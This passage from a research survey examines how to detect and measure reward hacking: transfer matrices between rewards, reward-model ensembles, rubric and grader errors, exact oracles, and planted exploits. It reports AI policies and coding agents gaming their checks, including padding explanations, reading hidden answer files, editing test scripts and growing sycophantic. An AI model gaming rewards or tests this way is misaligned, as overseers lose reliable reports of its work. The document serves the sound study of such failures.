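The ratio is unstable when π_j barely improves under its own reward, because the algorithm failed to learn from that reward or because the starting policy was already close to the maximum. Suppose π_j gains 2 points, give or take 2. A policy that gains 4 points under the same reward could have a transfer of anything from 1 upwards. In such cases, it would be better to report the raw gains and their uncertainty.

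The matrix need not be symmetric. Let reward i be average speed, and reward j be average speed minus a heavy penalty for the longest wait. Training on j also raises average speed, so T_ji is high. Training on i produces a policy that blocks ramps, which scores very poorly under j, so T_ij is negative. Averaging the two values would hide that only reward i encourages blocking ramps.

### Adding an oracle column

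We can illustrate this with the three traffic rewards from the opening example and invented scores. The oracle is the negative of the average commute in minutes, so higher is better.

| Policy | Speed | Little braking | Longest wait | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40 | −20 | −10 | −30 |
| Trained on speed | 60 | −11 | −60 | −55 |
| Trained on little braking | 56 | −5 | −60 | −54 |
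| Trained on longest wait | 52 | −11 | −4 | −24 |

Converting the three reward columns to normalized transfer gives:

| Trained on | Speed | Little braking | Longest wait | Change in oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 | 0.6 | −8.3 | −25 |
| Little braking | 0.8 | 1 | −8.3 | −24 |
| Longest wait | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | +6 |

Training on speed and training on the longest wait both have a transfer of 0.6 to the braking reward. But the speed policy blocks the ramps and adds 25 minutes to the average commute, while the other policy saves 6 minutes. Only the oracle column separates the two cases:

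| | True score rises | True score falls |
|---|---|---|
| High transfer from i to j | Shared competence | Shared exploit |
| Low transfer from i to j | Real improvement that j doesn't credit | Exploit specific to i |

The entries of −8.3 are large in magnitude because the longest wait could improve only from 10 minutes to 4, so their size means little. The negative sign still shows that the third reward penalizes the exploit.

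High transfer with a true loss can also arise when two rewards have different flaws. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model only to game coding rewards raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%. A policy that learns to exploit rewards in general may exploit a second reward in a way that training on the first did not reinforce. An analyst therefore has to examine what the policy does under each reward before concluding that the specifiers made the same mistake.

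### Reward models that differ only in their seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran an early large experiment of this kind on language reward models. They pretrained five models on general text at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries consistent with the article.

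On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For Reddit summaries at the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

The simplest optimizer they used was best-of-n selection, which samples n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. They scored the selected response under the model that chose it, under models with the same pretraining, and under models with different pretraining. Their averages for the largest models give these transfers:

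| | Average response | Same model | Same pretraining | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| Transfer | 0 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Assistant, best of 32 | 0.59 | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.96 |
| Transfer | 0 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Changing the fine-tuning seed removed about a tenth of the gain, and changing both the fine-tuning and pretraining seeds removed about a fifth to a quarter. Larger reward models did not close the gap. For Reddit summaries, transfer between reward models with different pretraining seeds was 0.80 at the smallest size and 0.74 at the middle one.

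A transfer of 0.76 can occur without any exploitation of a reward model. Suppose that two models' scores for responses to the same prompt are jointly normal with correlation ρ. If the best of n responses under model i scores, on average, m standard deviations above the mean, its expected score under model j is ρm standard deviations above the mean. The response that scores highest under model j averages m standard deviations above the mean under that model, so the transfer is ρ for any n.

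The Reddit data fit this pattern closely. Transfer between different pretrainings was 0.76 with both two and 64 candidates, even though the gap in raw score grew from 0.15 to 0.53. Ordinary imperfect correlation would produce most of that growing gap. Transfer that falls as optimization gets stronger would be evidence of an exploit.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that agreement between reward models fell during reinforcement learning. At intervals during training on Reddit summaries, they sampled five summaries per post from the current policy and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation declined, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak and the reward models had different pretraining. Some of this decline could simply reflect the policy's summaries becoming more alike, which leaves fewer real differences for the reward models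 to agree on.

### Exploits that the ensembles missed

They also tested whether combining five reward models helps. One kind of ensemble varied the pretraining seed and the other only the fine-tuning seed. The next table gives the results of reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries with the weakest penalty, using the average of the five models as the reward. A larger reward model scored the summaries.

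| Size of each reward model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

Both ensembles beat the single model at every size, and varying the pretraining helped more at the two smaller sizes. But with the smallest models, even the more diverse ensemble led to reward hacking. Its policy scored −0.37 under a penalty ten times stronger, so the extra optimization made the summaries worse.

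Eisenstein and colleagues then looked in the middle-sized models for specific behaviours that had spread during training. In the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human preference data were lists. After reinforcement learning, about 50% of answers were lists for three of the five ensemble members and for the ensemble as a whole. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors.

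Penalizing disagreement within an ensemble can't prevent exploits that all its members score highly. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members agree because the policy moves far from the preference data, where all the models extrapolate in the same way. Varying the seed can't correct a bias that comes from the data or the model design, since every member shares both.

The evidence that these behaviours are failures is partly indirect. The study used automatic evaluators and comparisons with the preference data, but included no human ratings of whether the list answers were worse. It is easier to see that a news summary is worse when it omits numbers.

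### Why another study found that ensembles worked better

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported much better results from a less diverse ensemble. Their five reward models shared the same pretrained model and preference data, and differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data. They rewarded the policy with the average of the five scores, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

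With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 responses, the two cautious methods showed no overoptimization, meaning that the true score never began to fall as n increased. Averaging overoptimized when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

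The main difference is probably where the labels came from. Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model both to label the preference data and to score the final policies. If the gold model overrated lists, a reward model that learned to overrate lists would count as correct. The remaining errors came from small models, limited data and randomly flipped labels, and such errors are more likely to vary with the seed. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and examined the policies' behaviour directly, so they could find mistakes that all the reward models had learned from the same data.

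The studies also differed in how they applied optimization pressure. Coste and colleagues tracked the true score during training, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence at each penalty strength. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a policy partway through training may not be the best available at that distance from the starting policy, so it may not yet have learned an exploit.

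The two results are compatible because reseeding helps with errors that depend on the seed, and Coste and colleagues' set-up contained few errors of other kinds. For specifiers who write rewards separately, the relevant quantity is how many of their errors are shared, which neither study measured.

### Controls

**Optimization pressure.** Policies should be about equally far from the starting policy when they are compared. Distance is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies assign the same probabilities to every response and grows as they diverge. For best-of-n selection, it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is 3.2 for the n = 64 used by Eisenstein and colleagues and 8.4 for the n = 12,500 used by Coste and colleagues, who therefore applied much more optimization pressure.

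Runs with the same number of steps or the same penalty weight can still differ in optimization pressure, because doubling a reward's scale has the same effect as halving the penalty weight. *EnGRICH* (2026) handles scale by converting each reward model's rankings of responses into a normalized reward. It trains four policies from the same starting point, on the same prompts and for 100 steps each, so that only the reward model differs. Also measuring each policy's final distance from the starting point would show whether they had all moved equally far.

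It also helps to fill in the matrix at several levels of optimization pressure. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) used a reward model to steer a language model's choice of words. The weakest setting showed no sign of reward hacking. At stronger settings the reward kept rising, but GPT-4 rated the steered answers as good as or better than unsteered ones less than 40% of the time. A matrix computed only at the weakest setting would not have shown this.

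Each reward should get several training runs, because two policies trained on the same reward can differ by chance. In *CriticHack*, five runs with the same starting policy and reward but different training seeds increased the rate of one exploit by 1.2 to 7.2 percentage points. Some of that spread is evaluation noise, but a single run could have been misleading. Having many matrix entries doesn't solve this problem, because the 90 off-diagonal entries of a ten-reward matrix come from just ten rewards. An analyst who wants a confidence interval should therefore resample whole rewards instead of individual entries. Similarly, Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 models per task and size come from only five pretraining runs.

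Some methods learn a reward and a policy together, collecting human feedback on the policy's current behaviour. That policy's good behaviour is weak evidence that the reward is sound. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze rewards learned in this way and trained new policies on them from random initial weights. In a simulated running task, they varied how much the original policy trained between rounds of feedback, learned ten rewards at each setting, and trained five new policies on each reward. With more training between rounds, the original policies performed better but the new ones performed worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the feedback then covered almost nothing but good behaviour, so the reward gave poor guidance to an untrained policy.

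A cross-scoring experiment should therefore freeze every reward and train every policy anew. For language models, this normally means starting from the same pretrained model, since starting from random weights would be impractical. The starting policy also should not have been trained on any of the rewards. In *CriticHack*, one of the two starting policies had already been trained on both reward models, so the results from the other are easier to interpret.

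An evaluator trained on the same data as the rewards may share their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model with this weakness, so they also asked PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data, which of two responses was better. Its judgments showed more reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) similarly compares the training judge with a stronger judge from another model family, but cautions that the stronger judge isn't ground truth either.

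*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trains policies on several public reward models, scores them under another one that it treats as the ground truth, and repeats the experiment with a different model as the ground truth. The repeat helps check whether conclusions about the policies also depend on which model is used as the ground truth.

Scores from a reward and an evaluator may be on unrelated scales. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports a policy whose rating under its own reward rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its rating under a separate evaluator fell from 803 to 502. It is informative that the ratings moved in opposite directions, but the gap between 1,972 and 502 has no meaning because each rating came from its own set of comparisons.

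### Two robot reward models with the same flaw

The clearest recent example of a shared exploit comes from *CriticHack*, which tested two reward models built by different teams. Robometer and RoboReward-8B both score a robot from camera images and a written instruction. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a common failure was to open the upper drawer instead. The simulator recorded which drawers had moved, so it could serve as an oracle. The changes after training, in percentage points for the first two columns, were:

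| Training reward | Correct drawer opened | Wrong-drawer failures | Robometer score | Transfer to Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +0.137 | 1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +0.057 | 0.42 |
| Simulator's measure of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | +0.062 | 0.45 |

Training on RoboReward-8B and training on the simulator's own measure transfer to Robometer to almost the same degree, but one made the robot open the wrong drawer far more often, while the other had little effect on that failure. An oracle column showing only the success rate would also have been misleading, because that rate rose in all three cases. The exploit shows up only when the oracle counts each kind of outcome separately.

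The policies trained on Robometer and on task completion ended up at similar distances from their starting point, so unequal optimization pressure doesn't explain the difference. However, Robometer and RoboReward were not developed fully independently. Robometer's developers had already reported that RoboReward gave high scores to robots that handled the wrong object, yet their own reward model has the same flaw.

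*CriticHack* also explains why successes and wrong-drawer failures can both become more common. Under weak optimization, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the behaviours it competes with. Most of the untrained robot's failures achieved little and scored low. Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures an average reward of 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all runs, and RoboReward-8B gave them 0.95, compared with 0.79. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with a mixture of successes and wrong-drawer failures.

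Under strong optimization, the highest-scoring behaviours matter most. In a more restricted version of the drawer task, these were mostly wrong-drawer failures, and the success rate fell when the optimizer concentrated on them. The same exploit can therefore accompany a true gain under weak optimization and a true loss under strong optimization.

The averages come from the starting policy's runs, so a researcher can calculate them for every reward before training anything. *CriticHack* used this check in nine experiments, and its prediction was right in all nine, including seven where it was made before training. Applying the check to many rewards would take little compute and give a first estimate of which exploits they share, but only for exploits that already appear in the starting policy's runs.

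### Separately written rewards

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, built complete cross-scoring matrices for rewards that a language model had written as short programs. They trained a new policy on each reward, in a card game and three simulated control tasks, and scored every policy under every reward in the population. But they wanted a varied collection of skills, so the rewards were deliberately written for different behaviours, such as running backwards or jumping on the spot. Low transfer between such rewards is a success, and there is no single intended task for an oracle to check.

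They also scaled each column so that the worst policy in the population scored 0 and the best scored 1. This scaling is less suitable for measuring independence, because every value depends on which other policies are in the population. In the traffic example, the policy trained on the longest wait would get 0 in the speed column, although it raised average speed from 40 to 52.

When the language model wrote each new reward without seeing earlier ones, the final policies had the least varied rows in the matrix. Their diversity score averaged 0.16 across the four environments, compared with 0.22 when the model modified existing rewards and 0.38 when another step of the system planned for variety. This fits the idea that separate requests to the same model produce similar rewards. The evidence is only suggestive, because the system discarded some rewards along the way and measured each method's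 diversity against that method's own rewards.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to include a full cross-scoring matrix for rewards that different people or models wrote separately for one task. Reward models that differ only in their seed are a poor substitute, because changing the seed doesn't change the preference data or the person who decided what to reward. Booth and colleagues' 30 rewards for the Hungry Thirsty task would be a good place to start, because the experiment would take little compute and value iteration removes the problems of unequal optimization pressure and unlucky training runs. P23's and P25's rewards are already known to favour staying at the water when food is nine steps away, so the transfer between them is 1 in both directions, while the true score is 0.

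## Separating errors in a rubric from errors in its grader

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer, and a language model usually does the grading. If a bad answer scores well, the rubric may contain the wrong criteria, or the grader may have given credit for things the answer doesn't contain. A more accurate grader can correct grading errors, but it can't add a criterion that the rubric's author forgot.

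*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a rubric error. The task was to state the probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, using evidence that included no prevention trials. The honest answer is that this evidence doesn't provide a probability. But a model-written rubric gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the reasoning that no trials means zero probability. The grader applied the rubric faithfully, giving 100 out of 100 to an answer with that figure and 36 to an honest answer.

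In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) distinguish item-sampling error, the gap between a rubric and the task's real requirements, from rating error, a wrong verdict on a criterion. Simpler names for these are "rubric error" and "grader error".

### Training on one grader and checking with three others

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured both kinds of error. In their data, each question has its own rubric of K criteria with positive weights w₁ to w_K. The grader gives a yes/no verdict on every criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

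R = (w₁g₁ + … + w_K g_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

Here g_k is 1 if the grader decides that the answer meets criterion k, and 0 if not.

In one experiment, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained on medical and science questions. One pair of runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, the model answered 300 held-out questions, and three reference graders from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Because only the grader differed, any disagreement came from the grading.

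The exploitation rate is based on newly credited criteria, which the training grader accepts now but did not accept at the previous check. It is the weighted share of these that all three reference graders reject. An invented example:

| Criterion | Weight | Credited before | Credited now | Reference graders accepting it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the likely diagnosis | 5 | Yes | Yes | 3 |
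| Lists three warning signs | 4 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Advises seeing a doctor | 3 | No | Yes | 3 |
| Explains why the drug is risky | 2 | No | Yes | 1 |
| Gives the correct dose | 1 | No | Yes | 0 |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10. All three reference graders reject the warning signs and the dose, which have a combined weight of 5, so the exploitation rate is 50%.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
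|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Most of the policy's gains late in training with the weak grader were credit that no reference grader would have given. Two larger policies trained with the weak grader on medical questions showed a similar rise. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the other policy kept most of its improvement. Each setting had only one training run, so the results don't show how much the rates vary by chance.

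The rate excludes older credits, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of all credits were wrong. The rate can also rise without any increase in errors if real improvements become rarer.

### The same kinds of error on different cases

The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Of 53,447 incorrect credits, 36% went to answers that met only part of a criterion, such as two of three required items; 35% went to answers that never stated the required content; and 29% went to answers that were on the right topic but made a different or vaguer claim. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general weaknesses of grading with rubrics rather than weaknesses specific to one model.

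Graders can share a weakness without making errors on the same cases. Suppose 200 of 1,000 criteria have several parts, and two graders each wrongly credit 40 of those 200 and make no other errors. They might make the same 40 errors or have none in common. If they err independently among the multi-part criteria, their expected overlap is 40 × 40 / 200 = 8 errors, compared with 1.6 if their errors were spread evenly over all 1,000. The shared weakness therefore increases the expected overlap, just as task difficulty does. The error counts from the training runs aren't enough to determine the actual overlap, because each grader scored a different policy's answers.

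Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave several graders the same 5,003 criterion-level decisions and compared their verdicts with human labels. One grader, Jev, returns probabilities without written reasoning. On Jev's most confident errors, three language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent.

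Some of this overlap may come from the rubrics. On six of the seven datasets that used rating scales, Jev and all three language models gave lower average ratings than the human raters. This could happen if the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out, in which case the apparent grader errors would be rubric errors.

### What requiring unanimity does

In the invented example, one reference grader accepted the explanation of the drug's risk, so that criterion didn't count as exploited. If two rejections out of three were enough, the exploitation rate would be 70% instead of 50%. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore describe their rates as lower bounds.

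That is only safe if the reference graders rarely make the same mistake. Suppose 30% of new credits are wrong, and each reference grader gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three reject

0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.1³ = 21.9%

of new credits, which is below the true rate. If they always make the same errors, unanimity has no effect, and they reject

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%

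which is above it.

Real graders are somewhere in between. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten graders, so together they were worth about 3.5 independent graders. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate models, including those from different providers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine graders were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

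Mahmoud's panel also shows signs of shared errors. Each reference grader agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria. On a separate set of answers labelled by medical and science experts, unanimous rejection matched the experts about as well as a single reference grader did. Requiring three independent graders to agree would probably have made more difference.

If a criterion earns credit in the reference reward only when all three graders accept it, a split vote lowers that reward without raising the exploitation rate. The gap between the training and reference rewards may therefore overstate grader error even when the exploitation rate understates it. Reporting the results for each reference grader separately, as well as for majority and unanimous votes, would show how much both measures depend on the voting rule.

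*Rubric Dropout* uses one stronger grader, so it doesn't have to combine votes. Its overclaim fraction is the share of criteria that the training grader accepts and the stronger one rejects, including any that the stronger grader rejects by mistake. The paper gives more weight to the trend than to the level, because a fixed bias in either grader can't make one score fall while the other rises. For the same reason, the fraction's rise from 39% to 65% is better evidence than either number alone, although the reference graders' errors could also change as the policy's style changes.

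### Errors that no change of grader can reveal

Every grader in these comparisons uses the same rubric, so the comparisons cannot show what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had the three reference graders compare answers from the original model with answers from the medical policy trained on the strong grader. With the rubric, the graders preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%.

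The ratings they gave without the rubric suggest why. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. Its answers had become nearly three times as long. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something and only 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted content, so even a perfect grader would have rewarded extra material that met a criterion.

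Graders working without the rubric still had general instructions that listed five qualities, including conciseness, and required a long answer with several errors to score below a short, accurate one. The result therefore shows a conflict between two specifications. Calling the rubric wrong assumes that the general instructions are closer to what users want. They probably are, since few patients would want a longer answer with more mistakes.

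*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim et al., 2026) found an even larger conflict with the same original model and a newer training grader. Training raised the average rubric score on medical questions from 22.6 to 35.7, but the trained policy won only 3.1% of comparisons judged without the rubric. Keeping the same training grader but adding a reward term for necessary and correct content raised the win rate to 68%. This is good evidence that the specification caused much of the problem, though the new term rewards some of the same qualities that the comparison measures. The instructions also matter a great deal, since the win rate for another version of the reward was 14% with one set of instructions and 65% with another.

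Grader errors also contributed to the loss of quality. In Mahmoud's medical runs, overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one.

### Crossing rubrics with graders

To measure both kinds of error in one experiment, a researcher can take two separately written rubrics, A and B, and two graders, 1 and 2, from different model families. This gives four reward specifications: A1, A2, B1 and B2. The researcher trains a policy on each, collects the exploits and checks which specifications reward them. Some possible results are:

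| Exploit | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic without making the required claim | Yes | No | Yes | No | Grader 1 |
| Adds invented references | Yes | Yes | No | No | Rubric A |
| Meets half of a two-part criterion | Yes | No | No | No | Grader 1's handling of rubric A |
| Pads the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both rubrics or both graders |

The scores alone don't show whether the error on the padded answer comes from the rubrics or the graders. If neither rubric has a criterion against padding, the rubrics share an omission, but if both have one, the graders share an error.

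The same design shows whether a second rubric or a second grader is more useful. Suppose each specification fails on 100 of 1,000 prompts, so independence predicts ten coincident failures for any pair:

| Pair | What they share | Coincident failures |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | Rubric | 60 |
| A1 and B1 | Grader | 35 |
| A1 and B2 | Neither | 20 |

Changing the grader leaves 60 of A1's 100 failures, while changing the rubric leaves 35, so a second rubric helps more here. Changing both leaves 20, twice as many as expected under independence. The excess could come from task difficulty or from mistakes common to both rubrics or both graders.

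Qin and colleagues provide real data on changing only the rubric, though without training a policy. Eleven models wrote rubrics for the same 150 tasks. Another model then read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score highly. The attack succeeded if this answer scored at least as well as an honest one and made claims the evidence didn't support. Attacks succeeded against 15 of the rubrics written by GPT-5.6-sol and 25 of those written by DeepSeek V4-Flash. The published comparison of the two implies that attacks succeeded against both models' rubrics on 13 tasks, compared with 2.5 expected under independence. The overlap ratio is 5.2, and phi is 0.63.

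Difficulty probably explains much of this. For the three models with published results by task type, most of the successful attacks came from two of the six types. Errors by the model that checked answers against the evidence could also contribute, since replacing that model raised the success rate in one test from 33% to as much as 76%.

Comparing rubric writers requires more than one rubric from each. When the same model wrote six rubrics for each of 45 hard tasks, there were 27 tasks where attacks succeeded against some of the six but not all. With only one rubric per writer, this random variation could look like a difference between writers.

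The effect of changing the grader also depends on the rubric. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six graders mark the same exam answers, and the choice of grader explained only 0.2% of the variance in scores. On a subset of the questions, removing the detailed criteria didn't measurably change the graders' reliability, but removing the official answer as well reduced it from 0.89 to 0.63 (on a scale where 1 means the graders are interchangeable). Lin didn't train a policy against the graders, so they might still differ in how easy they are to exploit. In *RubricEval* (2026), two of the graders checked whether the same set of answers followed instructions, and their average scores were 80% and 55%.

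Some graders barely respond to the rubric. *QEDBENCH* (2026) had several models grade mathematical proofs with two rubrics, one of which penalized methods too advanced for the course. Average scores were very similar under both. With such a grader, two different rubrics would appear to share nearly all their failures.

Researchers can check that a crossed design assigns errors to the right source by planting known faults. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, kept the rubrics fixed and added a bonus for a superficial feature, such as self-praise, to the grader's score. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) instead planted defects in expert-written rubrics. Researchers could plant one fault of each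 kind and confirm that the bonus appears only under the altered grader and the defect only under the altered rubric.

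## Establishing which high-scoring behaviours are failures

Two of the three traffic rewards favour blocking the ramps, so a majority vote among them would count this behaviour as a success. Scores alone can't show which rewards are wrong, whether the rewards agree or disagree. Counting failures therefore requires an oracle that doesn't rely on the rewards under test.

Oracles also make mistakes, and an oracle that makes the same mistake about two policies creates a coincident failure that never happened. The main kinds differ in cost, in how much they can judge, and in how easily their errors could match those of the specifiers:

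| Oracle | Cost | Coverage | How it could share the specifiers' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact computation | High to set up, low per case | Small, fully defined tasks | The researcher's formal definition may have the same omission |
| Planted loopholes | Moderate to set up, low per case | Only the planted exploits | The researcher chooses the flaws, so their overlap is not the specifiers' |
| Held-out tests | Low if the tests exist | Only what the tests exercise | The tests may come from the same task description |
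| Human judges | High per case | Broad, but weaker on long or technical work | Judges may share the specifiers' assumptions |
| Model judges | Low to moderate per case | Broad, but weaker on long records | The judge may have the same training data as a model that wrote a reward |

### An exact oracle for written explanations

Exact computation is usually limited to small tasks, such as the grid world that Booth and colleagues checked with value iteration. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to explanations written by a language model. The explanations concern authorization policies, lists of rules that allow or block an action such as sending an email. Each decision depends on ten features, including the user's role and whether the message contains personal data. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a computer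 to check them all.

A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. It is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any feature would make it insufficient. The oracle finds every minimal sufficient reason for a decision, and a fixed program extracts the features that the explanation cites. The true reward combines two quantities:

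- Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason.
- Recall is the largest share of any single minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites.

The reward is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), minus penalties for excessive length or stating the wrong decision.

Arunkumar and colleagues then degraded this reward in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each version for 150 steps, while the exact oracle scored every explanation. One degraded reward checks only whether the cited features are sufficient. Another keeps recall but drops precision. On 96 held-out cases, the results were:

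| Training reward | Final score under that reward | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.731 |
| Exact (average of two runs) | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Sufficiency | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Recall only | 0.974 | 0.692 |

The model trained on sufficiency learned to pad its explanations. One explanation cited eight features, of which only three mattered. It had a perfect sufficiency score of 1. Its recall was also 1, but its precision was 3/8, so its true reward was only 0.55.

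Training on recall alone led to the same padding because of how the two rewards are defined. Every sufficient set contains a minimal one, so an explanation with a perfect score for sufficiency also gets a perfect score for recall. A researcher who used one of these rewards to check the other would have concluded that the padded explanations were excellent.

One of the degraded rewards did no harm. When a language model replaced the program that extracts the cited features, the final true reward was 0.865, about the same as with exact training. This was a single run with one judge, but it shows that an imperfect judge can rank explanations well enough to train on.

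The sufficiency reward also did damage in a second implementation, but less than in the original experiment. In all ten runs, the true reward ended lower than with exact training, and in seven the difference exceeded two standard errors. The loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the smaller loss.

They also tested the trained models on real policies from public software. The padding carried over, with a recall of 0.965, but here the padding model had the highest average score of the six models tested (0.779, though the confidence intervals overlap). The oracle calculated the scores correctly, but its formula didn't penalize irrelevant features enough on these policies. The formula is itself a specification, so it can be wrong even when the oracle computes it exactly.

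### Planting exploits in games

A researcher who plants a loophole can record automatically when a model uses it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this in 21 text games. They gave the model access to a simulated file system and passed its every action through a layer of software between the model and the game. Twelve models each played five runs of three games in every environment. A run counted as a hack if the model triggered a planted exploit at least once.

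| Planted exploit | What triggers the label | Games | Average hack rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | Reading the file with the answer | 13 | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
| Bug in the game's code | Making a move that only the bug allows | 5 | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| Opponent's instructions | Reading the file that contains them | 8 | 17.5% | 0–60% |
| Opponent's input | Writing text that the opponent will see | 8 | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

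The software reliably detects the action but can't always determine whether it was a deliberate exploit. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the planted bug allows a larger disk on top of a smaller one, and a weak model might try that because it misunderstood the rules. The method also assumes that the original game has no bugs, because the software detects only planted exploits.

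Planted exploits can't show whether specifiers make the same mistakes, because the researcher decides which flaws each reward has. They are more useful for checking a study's other instruments. If a model judge detects 30 of 40 planted exploits, it misses about a quarter of exploits of that kind.

### Held-out tests, edited files and model judges

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three detection methods on the same submissions. They gave 154 hard programming problems to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents could read and edit the visible tests, but not a hidden set of up to ten tests per problem. A human reviewed the submissions that any method flagged.

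Adding up the published tables gives 14 confirmed hacks among 462 submissions. The methods performed very differently:

- **Held-out tests.** Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were hacks, three were shortcuts that work only for some inputs, and four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an edge case. Another four hacks passed every test, and three failed the visible tests, so this method missed half of the hacks.
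- **Edited test files.** Gemini deleted the test script five times after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up, and edited it once in a way that removed the time limit. Only the edit counted as a hack, and the program submitted in that case was correct.
- **Model judge.** GPT-5 missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged 1% of the other submissions. Most of its errors were borderline cases.

The model judge was clearly the best of the three methods here, but the miss rates are probably too low because Gabor and colleagues only spot-checked unflagged submissions. A hack that escaped every method would usually have counted as honest. Contest problems are also short, and Gabor and colleagues report that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found the same miss rate on more complex tasks but a false-alarm rate of 4.6%.

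An overlap study also needs different labels from these, based on whether a behaviour scores well and fails the intended task, regardless of how the agent went about it. Gemini's edited test script would not count as an exploit, because the program was correct. Three shortcuts by Claude Code would count, because they passed every test without solving the problem. Most of Claude Code's other shortcuts failed the visible tests, so they were ordinary failures.

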